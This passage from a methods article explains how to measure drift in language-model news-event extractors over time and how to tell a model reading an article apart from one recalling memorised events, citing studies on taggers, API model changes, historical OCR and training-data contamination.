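| Kinds of events | War breaks out and battles outnumber protests | Reweight the scores to a fixed mix of events |
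| Coding rules | Size bands replace exact crowd sizes | Label old and new articles under one version of the codebook |
| Spelling and scanning errors | A scan of a 1920 newspaper reads "Ostrcl" for "Ostrel" | Compare the scan with a corrected copy |

The right answer can change even if nobody edits the codebook. ACLED names state forces by regime, so a change of government in Marovia would change the correct entry for "police" in an identically worded sentence. Even the same coder, returning to the same texts a year later, would probably label some of them differently, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) point out in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*.

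### Name taggers trained on news from the 1990s

The test that best isolates the effect of time is on the simplest task, finding names. CoNLL-2003 is a collection of Reuters stories from the 1990s with labels on the names of people, organisations, places and other things. Researchers used it for almost 20 years to train and compare name taggers. Nearly all its test articles date from 5 to 7 December 1996.

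Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, collected Reuters stories from 5 to 7 December 2020, so the publisher, language and time of year matched those of the old test set. They labelled about the same amount of text by the old rules, mixing in articles from the old test set to check that they were following the original style. Their labels for those articles matched the original ones with an F1 of 95.5. They then trained more than 20 taggers on the old training articles and ran them on both test sets. These are the average F1 scores for seven of them.

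| Tagger | 1996 news | 2020 news | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | 91.0 | 72.6 | −18.4 |
| Stanford NLP | 88.3 | 76.6 | −11.7 |
| Flair | 92.5 | 87.3 | −5.2 |
| BERT (base) | 91.4 | 87.7 | −3.7 |
| T5 (large) | 91.9 | 91.4 | −0.5 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 92.7 | 93.3 | +0.6 |
| LUKE | 94.3 | 95.3 | +1.0 |

Flair and RoBERTa scored almost the same on the 1996 articles, but RoBERTa scored 6 points higher on the 2020 ones. The 1996 test set alone would have given no reason to prefer RoBERTa. All these taggers are far smaller than today's language models, so their scores are out of date.

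The small gains at the bottom of the table may not mean much. Liu and Ritter trained most of the models five times, and their error bars cover the variation between those runs but not the choice of articles, which come from about three days of news for each test set. The old test set also contains a lot of sports results and betting odds, which supply more than half of its people and organisations. Liu and Ritter found that removing these made no difference to the taggers' performance.

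### Drift or overfitting?

Taggers may score lower on the 2020 articles because the news has changed since the articles they learned from. Or researchers may have spent two decades keeping designs that happened to do well on one test set, which would have made the old scores too high. Liu and Ritter call the second possibility adaptive overfitting, and they looked for it in two ways.

A line fitted through all the taggers' scores had a slope of 2.729, so one extra point on the 1996 articles went with about 2.7 extra points on the 2020 articles. The slope would have been below one if designers had mostly been exploiting quirks of the 1996 test set.

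They then pooled the original articles and drew new training, development and test sets of the same sizes. A tagger that had overfitted to the old test articles should do worse on a new test set from the same period, but 15 of the 17 taggers they report did better. The other two were SciBERT, whose score fell by less than a tenth of a point, and a version of XLM-RoBERTa whose scores varied widely between runs.

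This second test is weaker evidence because Liu and Ritter drew only one new split, which may have been an easy one. The random draw also mixes the dates, so names from one week's news can appear in both the training and the test articles. That would raise scores and could hide a little overfitting. This problem doesn't affect the slope, and together the two results make overfitting an unlikely explanation for drops of 5 points or more.

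Liu and Ritter also found direct evidence of drift. Flair and another tagger, ELMo, are first trained on a large body of unlabelled text, which for both was originally news from 2007 to 2011. When Liu and Ritter used news from 2016 to 2019 instead, ELMo's score on the 2020 articles rose from 87.1 to 90.8, and its score on the 1996 articles hardly changed. The gap between Flair's scores on the two sets of articles also narrowed, but more than half of that change came from a lower score on the 1996 articles. Teams should publish both scores, because the gap alone would not show this.

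Liu and Ritter gave RoBERTa extra training on news from a single year and repeated this for each year from 2007 to 2019. More recent news tended to give higher scores on articles from 2020 (a correlation of 0.55), but the effect was tiny. The scores only ranged from 92.7 to 93.3, about as much as they varied between training runs.

They conclude that four factors help a tagger cope with newer text:

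- A transformer design, the kind of network behind today's language models. Most transformers lost less than 4% of their score, while older designs lost about 5% to 20%.
- More parameters. The smallest T5 model lost 2.6 points and the largest gained 0.6.
- More labelled training examples. Flair lost 7.8 points when it trained on a tenth of the articles and 5.2 when it trained on all of them. RoBERTa held its score even with a tenth.
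- Unlabelled training text from closer to the date of the test articles.

The factors are hard to separate across all the taggers because the newer ones tended to be larger, to be transformers and to be trained on more recent text. Comparisons within one family, such as the T5 models, are more reliable. Today's large models do well on all these factors except perhaps labelled examples, which zero-shot systems don't use. Their accuracy at spotting names should therefore fall only slowly on newer articles, though knowing which militia or party a name refers to is harder.

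### Actors that appear after training

Semnani and colleagues split LEMONADE by date, using articles from January to March 2024 for training and those from the following ten months for evaluation. Of the actors in the later articles, 44.3% never occur in the training set. The evaluation uses F1 to score how well models link actors to the database.

| System | All actors | Seen in training | Unseen |
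|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse (trained) | 82.7 | 84.5 | 12.6 |
| ZEST with GPT-4o (zero-shot) | 45.7 | 48.9 | 20.0 |
| OneNet with GPT-4o (zero-shot) | 23.7 | 23.2 | 30.4 |

Aya Expanse's overall score of 82.7 barely reflects its failure on new actors. New actors are numerous, but most appear in very few articles, so they account for only about 2.5% of the weight in that score. This may be acceptable for counting protests by country, but not for a project meant to notice new armed groups.

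Aya Expanse's drop from 84.5 to 12.6 overstates the effect of missing training examples. ZEST has GPT-4o describe the actors in an article, searches the database for matching entries and discards those the article doesn't support. It wasn't trained on LEMONADE, so training gave it no advantage on either group of actors, yet it scored 29 points lower on the unseen ones. Those actors are evidently harder to link, probably because they are more obscure. Aya Expanse fell by 72 points, and the extra 43 are a rough estimate of the effect of not having those actors in its training data. OneNet did better on unseen actors than on seen ones. It is much better with specific organisations (37.2) than with generic groups such as "Students" (10.5), and unseen actors are more likely to be specific organisations.

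A random split would have hidden most of this. Suppose a militia forms in June 2024 and ten articles mention it. Under a split by date, all ten are in the evaluation set and the militia is new to the model. If a random half of all articles went into training instead, the chance that none of the ten would be included is 1 in 1,024, so the militia would almost certainly count as seen. The test would then measure how well the model links a name it has already learned. Only actors with one or two articles would often remain unseen. A split by date is the fairer test because nobody can train a model on next year's articles.

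The problem probably grows as the test period gets longer. *Inductive Reasoning for Temporal Knowledge Graphs with Emerging Entities* (2026) reports on a related task, predicting future events from ICEWS, a database of political events. When the test period was extended from the last 10% of the timeline to the last 70%, the share of newcomers rose and every method did worse. But each extension also shortened the training period, so newcomers may not explain the whole decline.

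### Drawing a drift curve

A drift curve plots an extractor's score against the month in which the articles appeared. No one appears to have published one for a current large model that extracts events from news, so a team that needs one has to make its own. The procedure is simple, though the labelling takes time:

1. Fix the model version, the prompt, the settings, the codebook and the scoring script, and save a copy of everything the team can save.
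2. Draw a random sample of articles from each month, always from the same outlets, and have people label them. Include some articles from the first month without telling the coders which they are. If the new labels for those articles differ from the old ones, the coders have drifted.
3. Mark each name in the reference labels as seen or unseen. For a trained model, a seen name is one that occurs in the training articles. For a zero-shot system, it is one that occurs in the articles the team used to write the prompt, or in the prompt's examples. Keep this list fixed for the whole curve.
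4. Compute the score for each group every month, using the same mix of event types throughout, and plot the two lines separately. Record the share of unseen names as well.

The separate lines matter because the overall score can fall when neither of them does. Here is an invented example.

| Month | Share of names unseen | Accuracy on seen names | Accuracy on unseen names | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
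| 1 | 5% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 15% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 30% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The extractor's score falls 10 points over the year, although its score on each kind of name has not changed. Adding the new actors to the database, with good descriptions, would probably help more than rewriting the prompt. If the score on seen names had also fallen, the team would look for new vocabulary or a change in the coding rules. A zero-shot model's score may also drop at its knowledge cutoff, which would need separate tests.

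Monthly accuracy estimates are noisy. With 100 articles a month and an accuracy near 0.80, the difference between the first month and the twelfth has a margin of error of about 11 points. Fitting a straight line through all twelve months reduces the margin on the year's change to about 7 points, if the change is steady. Estimates for unseen names are noisier. If a month's sample has only 20 of them and the extractor gets about half right, the margin on that month's accuracy is 22 points. Pooling three months reduces it to 13, so accuracy on unseen names is better plotted by quarter.

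### Has the news changed, or the model?

A drift curve assumes the model stays the same. A team that uses a model through a company's interface can't be sure of this, even if it always requests the same version. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that many providers don't fully document their updates.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often models change. They monitored 189 endpoints, each serving one model from one provider, every hour for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download but which companies also rent out. None were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed a particular change. Two declined to give details, though one of them said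 it makes changes regularly.

Their method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. A program sends the letter "x" and requests one token of output (a word or part of a word), along with the model's probabilities for the most likely candidates. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the program averages them over many requests and compares one period with another. To test whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, it can shuffle the responses between the two periods many times and count how often a difference that large appears. In tests on small models, the method could detect a single additional training step.

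OpenRouter offers models from many providers, but only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through it return these probabilities. For the rest, *You've Changed* (2025) proposes statistically comparing the text a model writes at different times. Both methods can detect a change, but they can't show whether a team's extractor has become less accurate.

For that, the team needs a fixed set of labelled articles to run again every month. Suppose the extractor scores 0.86 on January's articles in January and 0.79 on June's articles in June. In June the team also reruns the January articles and gets 0.83. The total change then splits into two parts:

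change = (June model on January articles − January model on January articles) + (June model on June articles − June model on January articles)

The first part is −0.03 and comes from the model. The second is −0.04 and comes from the articles or their labels.

Because the rerun uses the same articles, the team can count the answers that changed. Suppose that out of 200 answers, 14 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, a net loss of 5 points. If the model hadn't changed, each switch would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time, so the result is reasonable evidence of a change. But a team that checks every month and treats any probability below 5% as a change has nearly an even chance of at least one false alarm a year.

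A model's scores vary somewhat even without an update. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera treat each F1 score as one draw from a range of possible scores, and recommend running the same task several times and reporting the centre and spread. They also warn that a steady F1 can hide changes in which articles the model gets wrong. In *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, a fixed version of GPT-4o answered the same physics question every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly cycles accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in its average score, so it is sensible to run the old and new articles in one batch, in random order.

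The model seems to matter more in some cases than in others. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) reports that GPT-4's F1 rose slightly, by 0.022, when researchers repeated 14 labelling tasks after six months in 2023. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe earlier work by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling in which results varied substantially when the same model repeated a task over several months. The exception was a Llama model run on the researchers' own machine, whose results varied less than those of human coders.

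Running a downloaded model locally is the surest way to keep it fixed. Renting an open-weight model is less reliable, since most of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected were in rented ones. Higton, Tucker and Barrie, in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, add that a routing service such as OpenRouter can send requests for one model to different hosts, so a team that uses one should choose a single host and record it. If a company is retiring the version a team uses, the team should run the old and new versions on the same articles before switching, then plot the new version's results as a separate line on the chart.

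### Old newspapers

The software that turns page images of historical newspapers into text introduces errors. Opitz and colleagues reproduce a sheriff's notice from a Tennessee newspaper of January 1920 in which "expose to sale" became "expore to sale" and one "Tennessee" became ".ennessee". When Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) cleaned old books for *A Language Model from 1913*, they found that scanning software also tends to break words in two at the end of a line. Older spellings cause problems too.

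A keyword search can miss a sheriff's notice that uses the phrase "expose to sale", while a language model can usually work out what the phrase means from context. *Narratives to Numbers* (2025) relies on this ability to build an index of economic policy uncertainty from American newspapers of 1800 to 1964. For the years after 1900, the new index correlates at only 0.33 with an older one. This doesn't show which index is more accurate, and a sample of hand-labelled articles from each decade would be better evidence of accuracy.

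Models without task-specific training have done less well at finding names in old text. *Named Entity Recognition of Historical Texts via Large Language Model* (2025) compared prompted models with the best trained taggers on the datasets from an earlier HIPE competition. The prompted models did worse on all but one dataset, and adding one example to the prompt helped most consistently. *It's All About the Confidence* (2026) describes a test on old music periodicals in which GPT-4o mini and a Llama 3 model did poorly on rarely mentioned names. Current models would probably do better on both tests.

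Boros (2026) provides the most direct recent measurement by year of publication, using small taggers trained on French newspapers from 1798 to 2018 and German ones from 1798 to 1950. F1 varied a lot from year to year before 1850, was steadier in the second half of the nineteenth century, and then fluctuated again, with a drop in German in the 1940s. Boros suggests that the small number of documents from those years, or inconsistent spelling, may be responsible. Age alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, so a team should sample every period it plans to use.

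Boros also tested whether giving the tagger the year of publication helps. She built the year into the model in five ways, each with two methods of encoding it. The scores were generally a little higher, but only one variant was significantly better than the model without the year (p = 0.041). With ten independent comparisons, there is about a 40% chance that at least one would reach the usual 5% threshold by luck, so this is weak evidence that the year helps.

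Other tasks, such as turning "Tuesday" into a calendar date or assigning the "isAt" label in HIPE-2026, require the publication date. The HIPE-2026 organisers supplied it with every article. Including the date adds only a few words to a prompt, so teams should do it by default.

To measure how much the scanning errors reduce accuracy, the team can correct about 100 articles against the page images and run the extractor on both versions. The events and labels are the same, so the difference in scores comes mainly from the errors. A third version with modern spelling would show the effect of the old spelling. A person should make the corrections, or at least check them, because a language model may replace a rare surname with a common one that looks similar.

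## Finding out whether the model already knew the event

Suppose a zero-shot extractor scores 0.88 on reports of famous events from 2023 and 0.655 on reports of last month's events. To tell how much of the gap comes from memory, a tester needs to know how often the model answers from memory and how accurate those answers are.

### A simple model of the score

Say that the model answers a share q of the items from memory and the rest by reading the article. If r is its accuracy when it reads and m is the accuracy of its memory, its overall accuracy is

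A = (1 − q)r + qm

Let r be 0.85 and q be 0.3. For famous past events, the model's memory might be right 95% of the time, which gives A = 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.88. For new events, the model can only guess. If 20% of its guesses are right, A = 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.655. The score falls by 22.5 points even though the model reads both sets of articles equally well.

Memory changes the score by A − r = q(m − r), so it helps only when it is more accurate than reading. Here it adds 3 points for famous events and subtracts 19.5 for new ones. Most of the fall therefore comes from guessing about events the model has no memory of. If the model relied on the article for those events, q would be zero for new events and it would score 0.85 on them, only 3 points less than on famous ones.

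The formula assumes that each answer comes entirely from memory or entirely from the article, but the two can combine, as when a half-remembered name helps a model make sense of a misspelt one. The example also assumes that q and r are the same for both groups of events. Famous events probably have a higher q, because there is more to remember, and perhaps a higher r, because reporters explain them more fully. The value of m covers only the items the model answers from memory, which are probably the ones it remembers best.

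A single score can't determine three unknowns. An extractor with r = 0.60, q = 0.8 and m = 0.95 would also score 0.88 on famous events but do far worse on new ones. A closed-book probe estimates m, and name swaps, which change the facts in the article, estimate q. The tester can then calculate r = (A − qm)/(1 − q).

### Asking without the article

In a closed-book probe, the tester asks the model for the answer without showing it the article. For the march in Ostrel, the tester might give the place and date, say that dockers marched, and ask for the event type. The question has to identify the event without giving away the answer. "How many marchers did the police injure?", for example, suggests that there was a clash.

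*NeoQA* (2025) tested for prior knowledge by giving OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo weekly multiple-choice news quizzes from June 2022 to September 2024, without any articles. Accuracy was higher on the older questions and dropped sharply around March 2023, though the model's reported cutoff was December 2023. On news it couldn't have seen, the model still scored above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, probably because common sense ruled some out.

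Lucky guesses are an even bigger problem with event types. On the Korean articles in LEMONADE, a model that always answered "peaceful protest" would appear to have nearly perfect memory. Death tolls have the same problem, because for most protests the right answer is zero.

A probe can also understate what the model remembers. A full article contains more cues than a short question, so the model may recall details when given the article that it didn't recall when asked the question. The probe's average also includes items that the model would never try to answer from memory. Even an accurate estimate of m doesn't show whether the model uses its memory when it has the article.

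Letting the model answer "unknown" cuts down on guessing. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, did this for share prices. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. They then read off the probabilities the model gave to "up", "down" and "unknown" before it produced a word. Their measure of recall is the sum of the first two:

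recall = P(up) + P(down)

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid drugs, and its shares rose by about 318% during trading the next day. When asked about Kodak for that day, with no mention of the loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Across all companies, average recall was well above zero for the years up to 2023 but almost zero for 2024, just after the model's December 2023 cutoff.

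This measures how readily the model commits to an answer, so a model that is confidently wrong would also score high. But some of the recall must have been correct, because the recalled direction alone predicted share returns in the years before the cutoff. The fall in 2024 may also have happened partly because the model's developers trained it to say "unknown" about recent dates.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether this memory affects the model's forecasts. They had it judge from a news headline whether a share price would rise, then fitted a regression:

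return = a + b × forecast + c × recall + d × (forecast × recall) + error

If d is positive, the forecasts work better for companies and dates where the model's recall is higher. Before the cutoff, a forecast one step more favorable went with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. Each standard deviation of recall added 0.067 points to that effect, or about a third. After the cutoff, d was indistinguishable from zero. Forecasts of company investment from earnings calls gave a similar but weaker result.

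An extraction team could likewise check whether its model extracts facts more accurately from articles about events it can describe without the article. But the result would be harder to interpret, because newspapers also describe famous events more clearly. The team would need to compare its model with one whose training data couldn't have covered the events.

### What a model can score without knowing the answer

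*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) made this comparison with questions about the US economy. It used ChronoGPT, a family of small models with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text from before the end of its year. For a question about 2015, for example, it used the 2014 version, whose training text can't have included the answer.

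In the main probe, the researchers gave each model a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the first official estimate of economic growth was above or below an annual rate of 2%. They scored the answers with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model leans more towards "above" for a randomly chosen quarter with strong growth than for a randomly chosen quarter with weak growth. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

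| Model | Could its training text include the outcomes? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, version from the year before each question | No | 0.48 |
| ChronoGPT, ending in 2011 | Only those up to 2011 | 0.64 |
| ChronoGPT, ending in 2024 | Yes, all but one | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Yes, most of them | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Yes, most of them | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | Yes, most of them | 0.83 |

The version with training data ending in 2011 could have seen almost half of the outcomes, but it still scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, which came after its training data ended. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute this to the models' assumptions about dates and eras. If a model tends to answer "above" for certain years, and growth in those years was strong, it will do better than chance without having seen the outcomes. An AUC of 0.64 is therefore no evidence of memory. It should be compared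 with the score on the same questions of a model whose training data ends before the events.

Six of the seven modern models passed this stricter test, beating the ChronoGPT versions from the year before each question by more than chance would explain, even after a correction for making seven comparisons. They seem to remember which years had strong growth, but their AUCs for comparisons between quarters of the same year were only 0.53 to 0.62, too close to 0.5 to show any memory of individual quarters. It is also unclear whether they remember more than the ChronoGPT version that ends in 2024, because their leads over it were not statistically significant after the correction.

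A second probe gave the date of a change in US interest rates and asked whether the central bank had raised or lowered them. Models that couldn't know the answer scored as high as 0.79 on 31 of these changes. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.95 on the full set of 74, which would suggest nearly perfect memory if compared with a baseline of 0.5. Arunkumar and colleagues don't know how the models that couldn't know the answer guessed so well, so they drew no conclusion from this probe.

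Models trained only on text from before a set date are useful for this check only if their training data contains no later text. Luo and colleagues mention a model with a cutoff of 1930 that correctly named who was US president in 1936. Later text can get in through scans of old books, which can contain modern library stamps and editors' notes. The examples that teach a model to follow instructions are another source of leaks, because people or newer models usually write them.

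In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built twelve models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and tried to prevent both kinds of leak. They selected web pages by the date a crawler copied them, so no page could contain later text. For the instruction examples, they allowed only words from that year's documents, plus a short list of words such as pronouns and conjunctions. They then tested how well each model predicted company headlines from different years. The predictions of the model ending in 2020 began to worsen steadily at about its cutoff, as they should if it had seen no later text.

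These models have 1.3 billion parameters and ChronoGPT has about 1.5 billion, so they are too small to be good extractors, but they can still provide a baseline for closed-book questions. An open model released before the events is a simpler alternative. If the extractor gets 45% of the closed-book questions right and the older model gets 40%, there is little sign of memory, whatever random guessing would score. If the extractor gets 80% right, memory is the likely reason, though a newer model may also be better at guessing.

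### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

The tester can also compare the extractor's accuracy on articles from before and after the model's training cutoff, which requires no special access to the model. Stated cutoffs are imprecise, so it is safer to leave out articles from the several months before the cutoff and start the later period after the model's release.

A fall in accuracy at the cutoff could still be ordinary drift, and the absence of a fall doesn't rule out memory. *Test of Time* (2025) reports that eight leading models showed no decline after their cutoffs on questions that a language model had written from research papers. When the researchers turned the same papers into fill-in-the-blank questions, a decline appeared. A known decline on an existing set of programming problems also disappeared when a model rephrased the problems without changing their solutions. The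 wording of a test can therefore hide the effect of memory. The same could happen if a news team had a model rewrite or translate its articles, so this comparison should use the originals.

In another case, the later articles were easier. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026) tested several systems that extract details such as titles and sources from documents. Of its 60 news and media documents, 27 were from after the cutoff, and no system did worse on those. But most of them were uniformly structured articles from major outlets, while the older documents were more varied, which the researchers think explains the higher scores. With only 27 documents, the margin of error is about 15 points for a field with 80% accuracy.

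Comparing famous events with obscure ones can remove some of these problems. Drift should affect both, but a model's training data contains much less about a march that one local paper covered. Economists call this difference-in-differences. Suppose reading accuracy before the cutoff is 0.85 for famous events and 0.80 for obscure ones, and new names lower both by 5 points afterwards. As before, q is 0.3, and m is 0.95 for famous past events and 0.20 for all others.

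| Events | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Obscure | 0.62 | 0.585 | 0.035 |

The fall for obscure events shows the effect of drift. Subtracting it from the fall for famous events leaves 0.225, which equals memory's contribution in this example, 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.20).

The effect would be much smaller for a model that uses its memory of an event when it has one and otherwise reads the article. It would score 0.88 and 0.80 for famous events and 0.80 and 0.75 for obscure ones. These are falls of 8 and 5 points, a difference of only 3. An effect of 22.5 points is easy to detect with 100 articles in each of the four cells, where the margin of error is about 18 points. The team would need about 2,600 articles per cell just to bring the margin down to 3 points, the size of the smaller effect.

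The method assumes that, if the model had no memory of the events, accuracy would have changed by the same amount for famous and obscure ones. A new war breaks this assumption if it fills the famous group with confusing battles and leaves the obscure group full of small protests. The team should also decide which events are famous by a fixed rule, such as the number of outlets that covered them within a week, because counting coverage over a longer period would favour older events.

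Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, provide data for such a comparison. They asked four Claude models and two Qwen models for probabilities on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a betting site. Half the questions resolved by the end of 2024 and half after June 2025. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

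Overall, the Claude models did slightly better on the later questions, but those questions were also easier to guess, so the improvement doesn't rule out an effect of memory. One Claude model's Brier score improved from 0.207 to 0.193, while the score for always predicting the average rate of "yes" outcomes improved more, from 0.233 to 0.215.

Li and colleagues then measured prominence by the amount of money traded. On the earlier questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's error was 0.026 lower for the most-traded third than for the least-traded third. On the later questions it was 0.019 higher, a shift of 0.045. The other three Claude models shifted in the same direction by about 0.02. Li and colleagues conclude that prominent events are easy when a model can remember them, but hard when they are new.

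The evidence for this is weak. The margin of error on each shift is about 0.04, judging from the margins for the full samples, so only Sonnet 4.5's shift is larger than chance would easily produce. The larger Qwen model also shifted, by 0.032, although Li and colleagues place both groups of questions after its October 2023 cutoff. If that is right, memory can't explain Qwen's shift, and a change in the kinds of questions people bet on may explain all the shifts. But the betting records go back to 2021, so some of the earlier questions may predate Qwen's cutoff.

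An extraction team can run the same check deliberately by including a model trained before any of the articles were published. If famous events appear to get harder for that model too, the difference-in-differences result reflects the articles rather than memory of the events.

### Was the article in the training data?

Some tests try to work out whether a model was trained on a particular text. A common one, Min-K%, takes the 20% of the text's tokens to which the model gives the lowest probabilities and averages the logarithms of those probabilities. The idea is that an unfamiliar text will contain more very improbable tokens than a text the model was trained on. The test requires access to the token probabilities, so in practice it is mostly used on open models.

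Arunkumar and colleagues checked Min-K% on OLMo-2, an open model whose training text can be searched. They searched that text for 14-word passages from the US central bank's policy statements and meeting minutes, and found passages from 68% of the documents published up to 2021 and from none published in 2023 or later. The last document they found was from 2 November 2022, about a year before the model's stated cutoff. A model's training text can therefore stop including one kind of document well before the stated cutoff. A tester who relied on that cutoff here would have wrongly counted about a year of documents as seen in training.

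Min-K% mostly picked up the type of document and when it was written, rather than whether the model had seen it. For the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, it separated documents that were in the training text from those that weren't with an AUC of 0.77. But almost all of the short statements were in the training text, compared with well under half of the minutes, and Min-K% separated statements from minutes with an AUC of 0.83. When Arunkumar and colleagues compared only documents of the same type from the same year, the AUC for separating seen from unseen documents was 0.54, indistinguishable from chance.

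News would probably cause the same problem. A news agency's short, formulaic earthquake report is easier to predict than a long magazine feature, whether or not the model has seen either. Comparisons should therefore use articles of the same kind, from the same outlet and the same few months.

Even a perfect test of this kind would show only whether the model had seen a particular article, not whether it knew the event. A model may know the event well from other newspapers without having seen that article, or it may have seen the article once, among billions of other documents, and retained nothing. For most teams, closed-book questions are more informative.

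### From forecasting to extraction

Most of this research is about forecasting, where remembering the event can raise a model's score far more than it can in extraction. A headline from 2020 doesn't include the next day's share price movement, so a model that remembers it has a large advantage, whereas in extraction the answer is usually in the article.

Yan and colleagues used 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 to measure the advantage in forecasting. They classified each headline twice as good, bad or neutral for the share price, once with the model whose training data ended the year before and once with the model whose data ended in 2024. The difference between the two signals helped to predict the next day's return. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference went with a return 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) higher, compared with 28.3 basis points for the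 signal from the earlier models alone.

Some of this premium may not come from memory, since the 2024 model also does slightly better on general tests than the earlier ones. ChronoGPT showed no clear premium in the same analysis. Arunkumar and colleagues also found none when they used models' readings of central-bank documents to forecast economic growth. But with only 50 quarters of data, they could have reliably detected only a reduction in error of about 9% or more, and their largest estimate was 3.4%. So a probe can detect memories in a model even when their effect on its results is too small to measure.

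In extraction, the scoring formula limits how much memory can add. The gain for famous events was only 3 points in the example above, and it would be zero for a better model that reads with an accuracy of 0.95. The numbers from forecasting therefore don't apply to extraction, but two lessons about method do. A closed-book score needs a baseline from a model that can't know the answer, and comparisons across time need articles of the same kind.

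Memory can still matter a lot for fields whose answers aren't in the text, such as the year in the database entry for the Ostrel police. It probably also helps with actors in general. Semnani and colleagues note that most language models learn from Wikipedia and tend to memorise common entities, while many of the actors in their database have no Wikipedia page. Memory can also affect scores on death tolls. If the reference label is the final toll and not the one in the article, a model that has memorised the final toll is marked correct for an answer that doesn't match the article. Teams should therefore run closed-book probes separately for each field.

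The most direct evidence on extraction comes from *Beyond Known Facts* (Amalvy and Huang, 2026). Amalvy and Huang took real facts from 2022, such as a footballer joining a club on a certain date, from a large database called YAGO. They also generated 4,209 fictional facts for 2026, using patterns in the old data to pick plausible combinations of real people and organisations. Llama 3.3 then wrote short news-style texts about both sets, and the extractor had to recover who did what, with whom and when. For the comparison, they matched the two sets by kind of fact and time of year.

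They tested Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, alone and in a system where GPT-3.5 helped standardise the relations. This table gives the F1 scores under the strictest scoring.

| Texts | System | Real facts, 2022 | Invented facts, 2026 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact each | Mistral-7B alone | 67.9 | 61.9 | 6.0 |
| One fact each | With GPT-3.5 | 72.9 | 70.1 | 2.8 |
| Two to four facts each | Mistral-7B alone | 84.2 | 83.0 | 1.1 |
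| Two to four facts each | With GPT-3.5 | 85.3 | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The differences are small, as one would expect from the formula for a task where the text contains the answer. Only the differences for single-fact texts are statistically significant under this scoring.

Amalvy and Huang also changed only the years in the single-fact texts. When they moved the real facts to 2026, Mistral's score fell by 2.0 points. When they moved the invented facts to 2022, it rose by 2.8 points. Memory of the facts can't explain this rise, because they were invented. The model evidently handles familiar years better. When real and invented facts have the same year, the scores still differ by 3 to 4 points for Mistral alone and by 2 to 2.5 points for the system with GPT-3.5.

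That remainder is an upper estimate of the effect of memory, since the invented facts may be harder to extract for other reasons. The method for generating them ruled out impossible combinations, such as a city supervising a doctoral student, but not unlikely ones. The texts are also much simpler than real news, and the models are several generations old. A larger model will remember more, which raises m and perhaps q, but it will also read better, so memory can add less to its accuracy. No one appears to have measured the net effect for a current model on real articles.

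### How a test set ages

Events too recent to be in one model's training data may be in a later model's. LEMONADE's test articles cover events from April 2024 to January 2025. Semnani and colleagues used the versions of GPT-4o mini from 18 July 2024 and GPT-4o from 20 November 2024. A model's training data can't include events after its version date, so GPT-4o mini's can't include the last six months of test events. For GPT-4o, the version date rules out only about the last two months. Training text usually ends well before a model is released, so both models' training data probably included little or nothing about most of the test events.

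Newer models could have learned about the events in LEMONADE during training. Li and colleagues give cutoffs between March 2025 and January 2026 for the four Claude models they tested, and every event in the dataset happened before the earliest of these. If one of these models beat GPT-4o on LEMONADE, better reading and memory of the events could both have contributed. The dataset has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen the reference labels.

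The cutoff chosen for a study can become outdated while the study is still under way. Li and colleagues used a single cutoff for all their models and counted questions from after June 2025 as beyond it. But they list Claude Sonnet 4.6's cutoff as January 2026, and about 480 of the 1,152 questions they counted as beyond its cutoff resolved before then. They also list its release as December 2025, a month before that cutoff, so at least one of the two dates must be wrong. A tester should look up each model's dates in its developer's documentation and set a separate cutoff for each model.

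Invented events stay useful for testing longer because they never become real news. Amalvy and Huang spent less than $10 to have Llama write all their texts, so a team could generate a fresh set for every new model. But testing on invented texts doesn't measure how well an extractor handles real newspaper writing. For that, a team needs a regular supply of new articles, labelled under the same codebook and kept off the public internet.

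Running an old model alongside the new one helps show whether the new model does better because it remembers the events or because it reads better. Suppose a team has labelled articles from 2024 and late 2026, and the old model's knowledge ends in 2023 while the new model's ends in early 2026.

| Model | Articles from 2024 | Articles from late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| New | 0.90 | 0.85 |
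| Gain | 0.10 | 0.07 |

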